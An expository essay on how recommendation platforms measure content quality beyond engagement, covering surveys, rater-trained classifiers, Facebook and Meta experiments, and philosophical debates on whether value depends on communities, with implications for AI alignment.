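Long holdout tests, in which a platform withholds a change from some users for months, can catch harms that take time to appear, such as growing boredom or annoyance. They are much less useful if the platform compares the groups only on the proxy it has been optimising. In summer 2018, Facebook's surveys showed a decline in perceived quality while its measure of daily users was mostly improving. Holdout tests can also entirely miss changes in what creators post, because the held-out users still see posts from creators who have adapted to the new ranking. To detect those changes, a platform would probably have to change the ranking for a whole country or language community, so that the people who post there have a reason to adapt.

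## Measuring quality with surveys, ratings and classifiers

Platforms can collect evidence of quality that doesn't come from engagement. They can ask users about a single item (an item-level survey) or give each item a quality score that is the same for every viewer. Both are common. Facebook (2020) said its ranking could take into account whether people said a post was worth their time, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were using item-level surveys.

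### From a few answers to a prediction for every post

The platform first shows a question alongside a small random sample of items. Random sampling helps because a minority of users produce most of the likes, comments and reports, and some do so strategically, for instance by reporting posts they want to suppress. Users can't choose to be surveyed, although they can decline to answer. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025), which describes a news recommender built for research, adds that surveys reach "passive" users, whose behaviour reveals little about how satisfied they are.

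Very few people answer satisfaction surveys. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese video company Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views and that fewer than 2% of these questions get a click, which is less than one answer per 10,000 views.

The platform therefore trains a model on the answers it has, to predict how any user would answer about any item. Jonathan Stray, who helped to write the workshop report, points out in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that this uses the same technology as predicting clicks. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) gives an example. Meta asks a random sample of viewers how well a video matches their interests, on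 a scale from 1 to 5, and converts the answers to yes or no. It then trains a small model whose inputs include the predictions that its main ranking model already makes. Finally, it adds the result to the ranking score:

score(user, item) = engagement terms + w × P(positive answer | user, item)

Suppose that in the invented example of four posts, a like still has weight 1 and a reply weight 10, but the platform also adds the chance that the user would say the post belongs in the feed, with weight 1. For simplicity, this chance is the share of the user's community who think the post belongs there.

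| Post (invented) | Engagement only | With survey, member of A | With survey, member of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An attack on B's politicians | 0.70 (first) | 1.65 (first) | 0.90 (second) |
| 2. A guide to flood-repair grants | 0.16 (fourth) | 0.78 (second) | 0.76 (third) |
| 3. A celebrity quarrel | 0.42 (second) | 0.72 (third) | 0.72 (fourth) |
| 4. A defence of a tradition dear to B | 0.27 (third) | 0.42 (fourth) | 1.17 (first) |

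The flood guide ranked last under any positive weights for likes and replies, but with the survey added, it ranks above the celebrity quarrel in both communities. It wouldn't if the survey had a weight of 0.5, so the designer still has to decide how much the survey answers should count.

Real predictions are much less accurate. When Meta's earlier rules of thumb identified a video as matching a user's interests, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of around 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If the relationship is linear, an item whose prediction is 3 standard deviations above average is expected to get answers only 0.6 standard deviations above average (0.2 × 3). If the distributions are also normal, people would prefer that item about two-thirds of the time to one with an average prediction.

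Some of this error probably comes from the answers themselves, since a person may answer differently on different days, which no model could predict. Weak predictions can also add up to a noticeable improvement over thousands of posts. But several platforms found that a model's accuracy differed between topics such as cats and politics, so a model may be less accurate on the posts that people worry about most than its overall figure suggests.

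The few survey answers can also get lost among the billions of clicks and views in the training data, so Li and colleagues give the model a separate part that learns only from survey answers. They then train the main ranking to place videos that people called satisfying above those they called unsatisfying.

### Scores from raters and classifiers

A quality score usually starts with a written standard. Raters apply it to a sample of items, engineers train a classifier to imitate the raters, and the classifier then scores everything else. The platform adds this score to each item's ranking score, or subtracts it if it measures something bad. Google's guidelines for people who rate search results run to about 200 pages. YouTube predicts whether a video is authoritative or sensationalistic, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge and advice. Some scores need no raters. Facebook,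 for example, has scored websites by their position in the network of links between sites.

Raters can check facts, which most users can't do while scrolling, but they know less than users about context. Whether a comment is harassment may depend on the history between two people, and a classifier trained on outsiders' labels will miss this. Raters also disagree when a label such as "civil" depends on their values.

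Posts that users rate highly in surveys sometimes also get higher quality scores. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether it predicted users would say they were "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

Quality scores can greatly change a feed if they have enough weight. Facebook gives news publishers a secret score for "news ecosystem quality", which normally plays a minor role. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, report that Mark Zuckerberg agreed to raise its weight a few days after the 2020 US election, when false claims about the vote were spreading. CNN, The New York Times and NPR became much more visible, and highly partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible. Some employees wanted to keep the change, but Facebook said it was always meant to be temporary.

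### The "bad for the world" experiment

Facebook's closest attempt to train a feed on goodness itself also became public that November. The company had asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people. This was especially true of the top 1–2% of posts by reach, according to an internal analysis quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. This doesn't prove that Facebook's ranking caused the pattern, because people might spread such posts on any platform, but these were the posts that Facebook users saw most.

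A team then trained a model to predict how likely users were to call a post bad for the world, and moved posts with a high probability down the feed. In early tests, people saw less objectionable content but also opened Facebook less often, which lowered "sessions", a number the company's executives watch closely. An internal summary described the results as good apart from the fall in sessions, which "motivated us to try a different approach".

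In the second version, the algorithm demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. People saw more objectionable posts than under the first version, and sessions and time spent did not fall. Facebook approved this version. A spokesman, Joe Osborne, said that the company never makes a change to the News Feed solely because of its effect on time spent. The entrepreneur Roddy Lindsay argued in an opinion piece for The Information that Facebook should have accepted a short-term loss.

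The fall in sessions is hard to interpret. People may have found the cleaner feed less useful or had fewer quarrels to check on. The fall might also have been temporary. Roose and colleagues don't report how large it was or how long the test lasted.

It is also unclear what the answers measured. Someone who calls an accurate report of a massacre bad for the world may be judging the massacre rather than the report, and most users have little idea how a post affects other people. Cunningham and colleagues mention a claim by former employees that Facebook chose this question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. They also note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers would justify a more controversial demotion. If Facebook did this, it used the survey partly to win acceptance for judgments it had already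 made, and the survey's agreement with those judgments is weak evidence that they were right.

### Whether quality brings people back

Longer experiments suggest that a fall in use after a few weeks can be misleading. Facebook kept one group of users on a ranking with fewer quality terms. The largest effects came from removing the terms against clickbait and "ad farms", low-grade sites that exist to show advertisements. After one month these users were more active than others by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active.

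YouTube got a similar result when it lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a group without the change.

A team that tested either change for only one or two weeks could easily have made the wrong decision. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for about four and a half years, told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept worse figures now for a benefit in two years, especially when nobody knows which changes will bring one. Still, clickbait and tabloid videos are easy cases, because they often disappoint the people who click on them. Neither experiment shows that accuracy or civic importance would bring people back.

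In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers improves retention, although several platforms said privately that it could. Meta has since published a detailed test, *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which compared three survey questions on a video feed in 18 countries. The researchers asked 63,708 people how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", and asked other users whether a video matched their interests or was worth their time. The questions appeared at random, even after videos that people had skipped, and the researchers gave more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom respond.

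A model with detailed data on users' activity predicted with 78% accuracy whether they would come back to watch videos the next day. Adding users' answers to the question about returning raised this to 83%, but their answers to the other two questions made no significant difference.

The researchers then built a model to predict this answer for every user and video. A video got a fixed boost if the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 0.76. If the chance was below 0.38, the video lost points in proportion to the gap. Videos in between kept their scores because the predictions for them were too uncertain. The table shows the results of a 14-day experiment.

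| Measure | Change, with 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 ± 0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169 ± 0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188 ± 0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36 ± 0.11 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527 ± 0.095 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6 ± 1.3 |

Bakhshi and colleagues describe these changes as percentages in one place and percentage points in another. Percentages make more sense for a count such as sessions. If that is what they meant, users made about three extra visits for every 10,000, and the true effect could be close to zero. The fall in complaints is larger and much more certain. The researchers say that two weeks is too short to establish a longer-term benefit.

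The survey question is also about returning, so the survey may be an excellent early sign of retention but still have all of retention's faults as a measure of what is good for users.

Two other company experiments also found improvements. In a seven-day test on two parts of Kuaishou's service, Li and colleagues raised a measure of weekly retention by about 0.04% and reduced "dissatisfied" answers by 0.7% in one part and 1.1% in the other. When Meta tested its interest survey with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta says that retention rose too, but gives no figure. A system trained on survey answers is likely to get better survey answers, so changes in other measures are more informative. On Facebook Reels, violations of the platform's content rules fell by only 0.34%.

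Engagement rose in all three experiments, so surveying users doesn't always reduce activity on a platform. But companies are more likely to publish successes than failures, and staff at the workshop said that some of their survey models had not correlated with retention.

### Checking what a measure captures

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the intended concept. A measure of socio-economic status that includes income but leaves out wealth is partly invalid, even if it records income accurately. Stray and colleagues say a measure should be plausible on its face, cover the relevant parts of the concept, agree with other accepted measures of the same thing, and capture something that different measures don't. They add that the people affected must be able to accept the measurement as legitimate.

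These checks are harder to apply than they sound. Li and colleagues defend their survey on the grounds that people who say they are satisfied with a video also engage with it more than usual. Bakhshi and colleagues defend theirs on the grounds that the answers overlap little with engagement and so add new information. Both arguments are reasonable, but a survey designer who can count either agreement or disagreement with engagement as a success isn't testing very much. A more convincing test would be to say beforehand where survey answers and engagement should diverge, for instance on posts that start arguments, and then check whether they do.

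A survey's wording also affects its validity. Cunningham and colleagues report that people often give different answers when asked whether a post angers them and whether it would anger others. Most answers on five-point scales are 4 or 5, so to separate good videos from very good ones, YouTube has offered options from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

### Value as a hidden variable

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) proposes a way to use behaviour without assuming that it equals value. It treats value as a hidden variable, V, which is 1 if the user values an item and 0 otherwise. Clicks, replies and other behaviours are evidence about V, and the system ranks items by P(V = 1 | behaviours). Before doing any statistics, the designer has to decide what "value" means, which is a normative choice. The designer expresses this choice partly by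 picking an "anchor", a behaviour whose relationship to value the designer assumes rather than estimates.

They tested this on Twitter's notifications, with the "See less often" button as the anchor. They assumed that nobody presses it on a tweet they value, and that before any evidence an item has a 50% chance of being valued. In the simplest version of the model, all behaviours are independent of each other once V is known. It follows that

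P(V = 1 | behaviour) = 1 − (rate of "See less often" given the behaviour) / (2 × overall rate)

Suppose users press the button on 1% of all notifications but on only 0.1% of those they retweet. The formula then gives a 95% chance that a retweeted notification is valuable. If they press the button on 3% of the notifications they click on, the formula gives a probability of −50% for a clicked notification, which is impossible.

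Twitter's data produced similarly implausible results. The simplest model gave negative values for almost every behaviour, and the researchers set these to zero. They traced much of this to people clicking on a tweet to see what it was, then deciding they wanted fewer like it. The final model accounts for this and for users having to open a tweet before they can reply to it.

| Behaviour | P(V = 1), simplest model | P(V = 1), final model |
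|---|---|---|
| Turning off notifications | 0 | 0 |
| Clicking on the notification | 0 | 0.65 |
| Watching a video | 0 | 0.77 |
| Following a link | 0 | 0.84 |
| Replying | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Staying for over 12 seconds | 0 | 0.95 |

The model can also learn from combinations of behaviours, which a weighted sum of separate behaviours can't capture. Spending a long time in the app is strong evidence of value if the user opened the app from a notification on her phone's home screen (0.91), but weaker evidence if she was already in the app when she clicked the notification (0.64).

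However, the results depend heavily on the assumptions. To estimate how clicks relate to value, the researchers assumed that users valued none of the notifications that Twitter had chosen at random and half of those its algorithm had chosen. The measure is meant to improve on the existing algorithm, but it assumes that the algorithm's choices are already better than random ones. The researchers acknowledge that an algorithm trained to get clicks may get more of them without providing more value.

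The figure for replies is also doubtful. Later research on X found that people often reply to posts that clash with their values. Someone who enjoys correcting strangers may never press "See less often", so the model would count her replies as strong approval. A different anchor, such as a survey answer, might give replies a much lower value. Milli, Belli and Hardt recommend comparing the measure with surveys, and revising it if more people complain or leave once the platform starts optimising for it. Their test checked only whether the relationships between behaviours looked sensible.

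### Language models as judges

Language models make quality scores cheaper. A platform can give a model its written guidelines and have it score every post, including posts too new to have any engagement. This seems to work fairly well for qualities visible in the text, such as the anger and partisanship that GPT-4 labelled in the study of Twitter feeds by Milli, Carroll and colleagues. It is harder to tell from the text whether a post is true or good for its readers. Staff at the workshop expected labelling to become cheaper and faster, but did not settle how much people should stay involved in decisions about individual posts.

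Researchers also use language models to stand in for users. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026) tested recommenders on simulated users, and the rankings were much the same with three different language models. This is evidence that the method is reliable, but the rankings could still be wrong, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) assumes that users can't properly describe their own preferences. If so, a model that relies on a user's description of herself will also miss some of what she wants.

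Publishers can use the same tools. A publisher could have a language model rewrite a story until a similar model rated it thoughtful and balanced, without checking any of the facts. A platform could guard against this by regularly comparing its model's scores with new human ratings of a random sample of stories, though it would have to keep paying the raters.

### Training on what people endorse later

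Most surveys collect reactions within seconds. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a rough research note on tools that could help people make better decisions, proposes recommenders that aim for long-term endorsement, meaning that users are still happy weeks later with what they saw. The system would ask people to rate items again after a few days, occasionally interview them in more depth, and note which items led them to other things they found worthwhile. It would also learn when they would rather have taken a walk or gone to sleep. Training a feed on the likelihood that users return does little to reward such suggestions.

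This target is closer than any of the measures above to what a user would endorse on reflection, but the data would be very scarce. Kuaishou gets less than one answer per 10,000 views to a one-tap question, and people may not remember a video a week later or know whether it did them any good. Forethought hopes that detailed interviews with a few people could teach a model to predict endorsement from more plentiful data. It also recognises that a good system needs data on long-term preferences, which may take a good system to collect. Another weakness of later ratings is that a feed can raise them by changing its users' tastes.

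The main commercial objection is that a platform that had such a recommender might not want to use it. Griffith, who had built a recommender for a job site about twelve years earlier, argues in *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations* that a simple algorithm worked well there because employers were paying for good matches and job seekers wanted them too. But a dating app that charges its users loses a customer whenever it finds somebody a lasting partner. If people on a social network became happier and spent 30% less time there, they would see 30% fewer advertisements, and a manager would soon have to "balance" their happiness against revenue.

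Facebook's decision to launch the weaker "bad for the world" model fits this prediction well. The job site fits it less neatly than Griffith suggests, because it shows that a company can lose money by helping its customers even when they all want the same thing. The site's recommendations earned nothing directly and drew people away from the search page, which did earn money. This cost the site thousands of dollars a day.

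The long experiments at Facebook and YouTube are a partial answer to Griffith, since they suggest that quality can pay for itself eventually, but only when it keeps people using the platform. A user who gladly spends half an hour less each day on a social network is worth less to its advertisers, even if she stays loyal. Forethought suggests building add-ons that filter existing feeds, or new platforms that users pay for. The browser extension used in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge shows that add-ons are technically possible, at least on desktop computers, but Griffith expects platforms to block any that cost them money.

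The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) regards the settings that users choose for themselves as the best evidence of what they want in the long term. Because few people change their settings, it accepts surveys, and predictions based on them, as alternatives. It also recommends external surveys of how many users regret their time on a platform or feel they have lost control of it. A platform couldn't change the wording of such a survey to improve its results, and widespread regret would be strong evidence against the claim that people return because the feed is good for them.

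## Whether what is good depends on communities and contexts

A platform can learn from a survey what a community thinks of a post, but not whether the community is right. In the invented example of four posts, 90% of community B and 15% of community A think that the defence of B's tradition belongs in the feed. These figures alone don't show that the post is good in B and bad in A and that there is nothing further to find out, though this may be true. People who say that what is good "depends on the community" can mean at least four things.

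| Claim | What it would mean for the defence of B's tradition |
|---|---|
| Communities judge differently | Most of B approve of the post and most of A don't |
| What is good depends on setting and purpose | The post may suit a forum about B's history but not a page of flood warnings |
| Being good consists in a community's endorsement | B's approval makes the post good in B |
| Nobody has the authority to impose one standard | Even if the post is bad, A has no right to decide what B reads |

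### Why disagreement isn't enough

If two communities disagree about whether a vaccine is safe, at least one of them is mistaken, and neither community's belief makes the vaccine safe. Anyone who infers from disagreement about what is good that endorsement makes things good must therefore argue that goodness is unlike vaccine safety. Relativists often argue that people who agree on all the relevant facts still disagree about what is good, which would be surprising if there were a truth for them to find. Realists, who think there is such a truth, can answer that people rarely agree on all the facts, and that self-interest and upbringing distort moral judgment far more than they distort arithmetic.

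The importance of setting and purpose is much less controversial. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, observe that a moderator should allow different things in a comedy forum and in a company's technical support forum. A realist can accept this, just as she can accept that a heavy coat is good in winter and bad in summer. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, arguing against relativism in *The New York Review of Books* in 1983, agreed that detailed conclusions about justice in America need not apply to ancient Babylon. But he thought people need general principles to decide which local facts matter, and should accept those principles because they seem right, not because they are customary.

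A person can also believe that there is a right answer and that nobody may impose it. Someone who believes in one true religion can oppose a state church, either because she thinks forced belief is worthless or because she doesn't trust any government to choose the right religion. *Against Coercion* (2026) notes that even if moral values are real, what they are and how humans or AI systems could discover them remain open questions. A platform's operators might likewise doubt their own ability to find the right answer.

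The view that endorsement makes things good does not imply tolerance either. If community A endorses imposing its standards on everyone, imposing them is good by A's standards, and people in community B can object only by appealing to their own standards.

### What suitable judges would value

Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste*, accepts that beauty exists only in the mind of the perceiver, but he denies that all tastes are equally good. He points out that nobody takes seriously a person who considers the minor poet John Ogilby Milton's equal. He argues that some things are naturally suited to please human beings, and that people often fail to feel this pleasure because something interferes, just as a man with a fever can't judge flavours.

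Hume therefore relies on good judges, whose joint verdict is the standard of taste. They have strong sense, notice small differences, have practised judging and compared many works, and are free of prejudice. He illustrates the ability to notice small differences with a story from *Don Quixote*, in which two men taste a barrel of wine. One thinks it good apart from a hint of leather, and the other apart from a hint of iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

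Critics have accused Hume of arguing in a circle, since we seem to recognise good judges by their liking for good works. He replies that whether a person is practised or prejudiced is a question of fact, which people can investigate like any other. The reply is reasonable, but few works of art contain anything that could prove a judge right, and prejudice is hard to notice in oneself. Hume himself calls the Koran "wild and absurd", and uses "a peasant or Indian" as his example of someone whom the crudest painting would impress. A platform that appoints expert raters could overlook prejudice in the same way.

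Hume's standard leaves room for personal taste. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at any age. People also enjoy stories about customs like their own, and Hume doesn't blame them for it. He is stricter about morals, and thinks a poem that portrays vice without condemning it is worse for that reason, whatever its first audience thought.

The American philosopher David Lewis applied a similar idea to value in general. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, proposes that a thing has value exactly when we would tend to value it in ideal circumstances. For Lewis, valuing a thing means wanting to want it, so he relies on the kind of second-order desire that Brown takes from Frankfurt. The ideal conditions are, roughly, imagining the thing as fully as possible. Philosophers call such theories response-dependent, because they explain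 value in terms of how people would respond. Smith (1989) offers one for moral rightness. Lewis described his own view as "subjectivism with bells and whistles", according to Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*

On Lewis's theory, people can be wrong about what is good, for example when a community approves of something only because its members have never properly imagined it. But the theory needs to specify who "we" are. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, discusses the problem that people may not all respond alike, even under ideal conditions. If "we" means all human beings, there may be very few values. If it means people like the speaker, then a member of A who calls the defence of the tradition bad and a member of B who calls it good may both be right, and it is hard to explain why they feel they are contradicting each other.

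Lewis also thought it impossible for values to differ from what we are disposed to value, and challenged doubters to describe a specific case. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, responds with examples such as someone who cares a great deal about having spotless surroundings but doubts that spotlessness has much value. If that doubt makes sense, Lewis hasn't captured what people ordinarily mean by value. Svavarsdóttir thinks his theory might still be worth adopting as a reform of the concept.

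### What a good means to a community

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political theorist Michael Walzer starts from communities instead of individual responses. He argues that people create goods together and give them shared meanings, and that these meanings determine how a society should distribute the goods. Reiner (2025) explains in *Walzer and Justice* that affection is a proper reason for starting a romance, but becomes nepotism when it decides who gets a public office. Walzer worries most about people using one good, usually money or political power, to get all the others.

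A place near the top of a feed is also a good that somebody has to distribute. Whether Walzer would object to Twitter's 2023 boost for paying subscribers depends on what the feed means to its users. If they think a post earns a high place by being worth reading, he would probably object that money had bought what it shouldn't. He would have little reason to complain if they see the feed as advertising space.

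Dworkin's main criticism in his review of the book was that the meanings are not shared. Walzer replied that people can argue about a tradition from inside it, as judges argue about hard cases in law, and that some interpretations are deeper and less partisan than others. He distinguished these arguments from disagreements between people with radically different traditions, who may have to negotiate a political settlement.

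This shows that people can disagree and still have shared meanings, but Dworkin asked in reply what could make one interpretation better than another. Americans have public programmes that pay for some poor people's medical care, but the rich can buy better care. One could equally well interpret this as showing that medicine belongs to the market, with a few exceptions that should go, that it belongs to those who need it, with some backsliding, or that justice requires exactly the existing mixture. Dworkin saw no way to choose between these interpretations without a principle of justice that doesn't come from the practice itself. Without one, he thought, political theory would be "only a mirror" of a community's agreements and divisions. In his letter, Walzer calls some interpretations deeper than others, but he doesn't explain how to tell which are deeper without relying on a view about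 which are more just.

Barry objects that a good's meaning determines who should get it only if that meaning already includes a rule for distributing it. For instance, everyone might agree that a news feed is meant to inform people and still disagree about whether a war abroad should rank above a local school closure.

### Disputes that nobody can win

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, tries to explain why people never stop arguing about what counts as art, democracy or a Christian life. He imagines a championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no referees. The title belongs to whichever team plays best, but one team excels at speed, another at direction, and others at height or spin. At any moment, everybody can agree which team has the largest and loudest group of supporters, and Gallie calls that team the "effective" champion. The other supporters still believe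 that their own team plays best. They try to win people over because they think they are right, and not just to become the majority.

Gallie calls a concept essentially contested if people use it to praise an achievement that has several parts, if they can reasonably rank those parts differently, and if nobody can predict how the achievement will have to adapt to new circumstances. Each side must also know that others dispute its use of the concept, and have some appreciation of the others' criteria.

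The teams could still be playing different games and using one word for all of them. Gallie therefore adds two more conditions. All sides must trace their use of the concept to the same admired example, as many political movements do with the French Revolution, and their rivalry must plausibly help to sustain the original achievement.

"Quality journalism" seems to be a contested value. Most journalists admire some of the same famous investigations, but one may care most about accuracy, another about independence from the powerful, and a third about usefulness to local people. A classifier that scores stories for quality has to apply one ranking of these virtues, and more accurate labels would not make that ranking the correct one.

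Gallie thinks the dispute can be rational even though no argument will ever persuade everybody. He doesn't think that each side is right by its own standards, or that the argument is only a clash of tastes. A brilliant display of speed can give a wavering supporter a good reason to change teams, and those who don't change can still feel its force. People who recognise that their opponents will always have a point may argue better, but he admits that they may instead decide to stop arguing and crush them. Rivalry can also do more harm than good, for instance if it produces "savage political cleavages".

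### Can a whole community be wrong?

In the simplest form of relativism, whatever a community actually approves of is good there, with no appeal to ideal conditions, good judges or deep interpretations. Part of its appeal is that it requires nothing mysterious. People obviously desire and value things, and anti-realists doubt that there are any values beyond this. The philosopher interviewed in 3:16's *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy, and Also What Nietzsche Does* once found this sort of view convincing but now argues against it.

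The simple view has difficulty explaining dissent. Suppose a woman says that everyone around her approves of slavery, but that it is wrong. If "wrong" means that her community disapproves, she has contradicted herself. Yet her neighbours understand her, and most people today think such dissenters were right. The simple view also makes abolition look like a change of fashion. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, make the same complaint about models that represent people's values as a bare list of preferences, because the list changes without any record of whether there was a good reason for the change.

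Walzer gives a good reply on behalf of many dissenters in his Tanner Lectures, where he presents social criticism as a kind of interpretation. Critics seldom invent new principles and more often complain that a society is betraying its own, for example by punishing the poor instead of the guilty. The woman could then be right about what her neighbours' own ideas of dignity require, even if they all disagree with her.

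This doesn't help a dissenter in a society whose principles are consistently cruel. A caste system that all its members sincerely accepted would seem to be just by Walzer's standard, which is one reason Dworkin called him a relativist. *Michael Walzer's Situated Justice* defends him by finding principles in his work that hold across cultures, including mutual respect and opposition to domination. If Walzer relies on these principles, he can condemn the caste system, but only because some of what is good does not depend on what a particular community endorses.

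On Lewis's theory, the woman can say that her neighbours would reject slavery if they fully imagined being enslaved. She may well be right, but this is a prediction about psychology, and a realist would say that slavery would be wrong even if the prediction were false. Lewis denies that different things would have been good if people had had different dispositions, but admits that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying this.

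A second difficulty is that communities overlap and are divided within themselves. Dworkin wrote that moral traditions "are not clubs" in which each person has a single membership. American liberals and religious conservatives share an abstract idea that the state must treat everyone justly, but disagree about what this requires. In the invented example, A has 60% of the platform's users and B has 40%. If the whole platform is one community, 65% of it approves of the attack on B's politicians and only 45% approves of the defence of B's tradition. If A and B are separate communities, 90% of B approves of the defence and only 20% approves of the attack. So on the simple view, drawing the boundary differently changes which posts are good.

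A relativist can answer that people belong to many communities and that the setting shows which one matters. That works for a chess forum, where everybody knows whose standards apply, but it works badly for a general feed that mixes a person's relatives, colleagues and political opponents.

Communities may also agree out of ignorance or fear. Everyone may approve of a medicine because nobody knows it is harmful, or praise a leader because critics lose their jobs. We could count only agreement that is informed and free, but Edelman and colleagues argue that somebody then has to decide what counts as full information, and that preferences alone can't settle this. One possible answer is to use conditions that the people themselves accept. Most people who discover they were misled withdraw their approval, so they already treat being informed as an improvement. Pressure is harder to define, because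 an upbringing that gives a child her values also puts pressure on her.

### Why endorsement is not popularity

If endorsement makes things good, it may seem that a platform should simply count likes. For Hume and Lewis, though, being good means something like this:

x is good in a community ⇔ its members, or its good judges, would endorse x under suitable conditions

Popularity, by contrast, includes engagement from people who barely looked at the item, from people outside the community, and from people who replied because they hated it.

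The Music Lab experiments show how far popularity can diverge from value. A middling song could be a hit in one world and a failure in another, although the listeners in each were alike on average. If they had listened carefully to all the songs, they would presumably have come to value much the same ones in every world. On Lewis's theory, the song's value was therefore roughly constant while its popularity varied, so value and popularity can't be the same thing. This argument doesn't assume that songs have any value apart from listeners' responses.

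The argument applies less obviously to Walzer, because he has no fixed list of ideal conditions. But he asks for the best interpretation of what a good means to people, and a count of their clicks is at most evidence for an interpretation. Gallie doesn't think endorsement makes anything good, and his example of "effective" champions shows that the largest following need not settle who plays best.

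A relativist could avoid this conclusion by saying that whatever most members currently approve of is good, however ignorant or frightened they are. She would still need to ask members what they approve of, because likes don't reliably show it. In the invented example, the celebrity quarrel has the highest chance of a like, but only 30% of each community thinks it belongs in the feed. To equate popularity with goodness, she would have to hold that attention itself makes things good, which none of these philosophers believes.

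Popularity can still be evidence of what people would endorse, especially when the circumstances are closer to the ideal ones. The share of readers who recommend a story after reading it is more informative than the number who open it, because those who have read it at least know what they are recommending. Hume gives weight to admiration that lasts. He thinks authority or prejudice can make a bad poet fashionable for a while, but that Homer still pleased readers in Paris and London after two thousand years because his appeal didn't depend on either. A feed has to rank posts within minutes, but it could give some weight to whether people from different places still recommend an item a year later. Even lasting admiration is imperfect evidence, since schools and publishers help decide which old books people read.

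### Proposals for AI

Several researchers have used these ideas to ask what an AI system should aim at when people disagree. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that designers need fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, and don't have to discover the true morality. He considers three ways to find such principles: looking for values that different traditions already share, such as human rights; asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society; and combining people's views through a fair procedure. This approach suits someone who thinks there may be a right answer but nobody is entitled to impose it.

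People also disagree about fairness. Gallie includes social justice among his contested concepts because some people base it on merit and others on cooperation and a decent life for all. On a video platform, one person may think it fair to give the best videos the most exposure, while another thinks every creator should get a turn. Gabriel could reply that people need to agree only on principles for AI, which is probably easier than agreeing on a whole theory of justice. But a platform would still have to choose a voting rule or some other procedure, and people who expect to lose under it may call it unfair.

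Leibo and colleagues are more sceptical of looking for agreement. They reject the idea that society has a hidden common goal and that all disagreement comes from misunderstanding. They argue that societies work despite deep disagreements because people have ways of preventing and resolving conflicts. One is a shared sense of what is appropriate, which between strangers depends on norms. A community maintains these norms through conventional patterns of approval and disapproval. Some norms are written rules, while others, such as how close to stand to somebody, are hard to put into words.

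This is useful for feeds because it explains how a post can be fine in one group and offensive in another. Appropriateness also differs from popularity, since people may click on a cruel joke and still scold whoever posted it. However, these norms depend on what people actually approve and disapprove of, whether or not they are informed or free, so an AI system that learned the norms would also learn a community's prejudices. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that appropriateness is often arbitrary and can stabilise bad behaviour. They also say that one person acting alone can't change what is appropriate between strangers. A dissenter may therefore be acting inappropriately even when she is right, and a system trained only to be appropriate would tend to side against her.

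A later paper by Leibo and others, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), questions what it calls the Axiom of Rational Convergence. This is roughly the assumption that reasonable people would end up agreeing on values if they had enough information and time to talk. The paper compares it to Euclid's parallel axiom, under which exactly one parallel to a line passes through any point not on it. Mathematicians can replace that axiom and get a different but consistent geometry. The paper suggests that researchers can similarly drop the assumption of convergence and develop a consistent approach to AI safety in which communities keep their differences.

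The comparison with geometry has limits. Several geometries are consistent, but physics has to determine which one describes physical space. Similarly, whether informed people would converge is partly a question of fact, and the answer may differ by topic. For example, they might come to agree about slavery but never about opera. Dropping the axiom also doesn't refute realism, because people could permanently disagree about something that has a true answer. Dropping it still makes sense as a precaution, because a platform that expects everyone to agree eventually may be too willing to treat the people who still disagree as mistaken.

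Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose judging an AI system by the norms of its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, instead of by how well it satisfies preferences. The people the system affects would negotiate and agree on those norms. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) explains how this proposal changes the meaning of training data. A rater who picks one of two chatbot answers may be judging which is the better answer of its kind rather than showing what she wants for herself, as a judge at a dog show can pick the best poodle without wanting a poodle.

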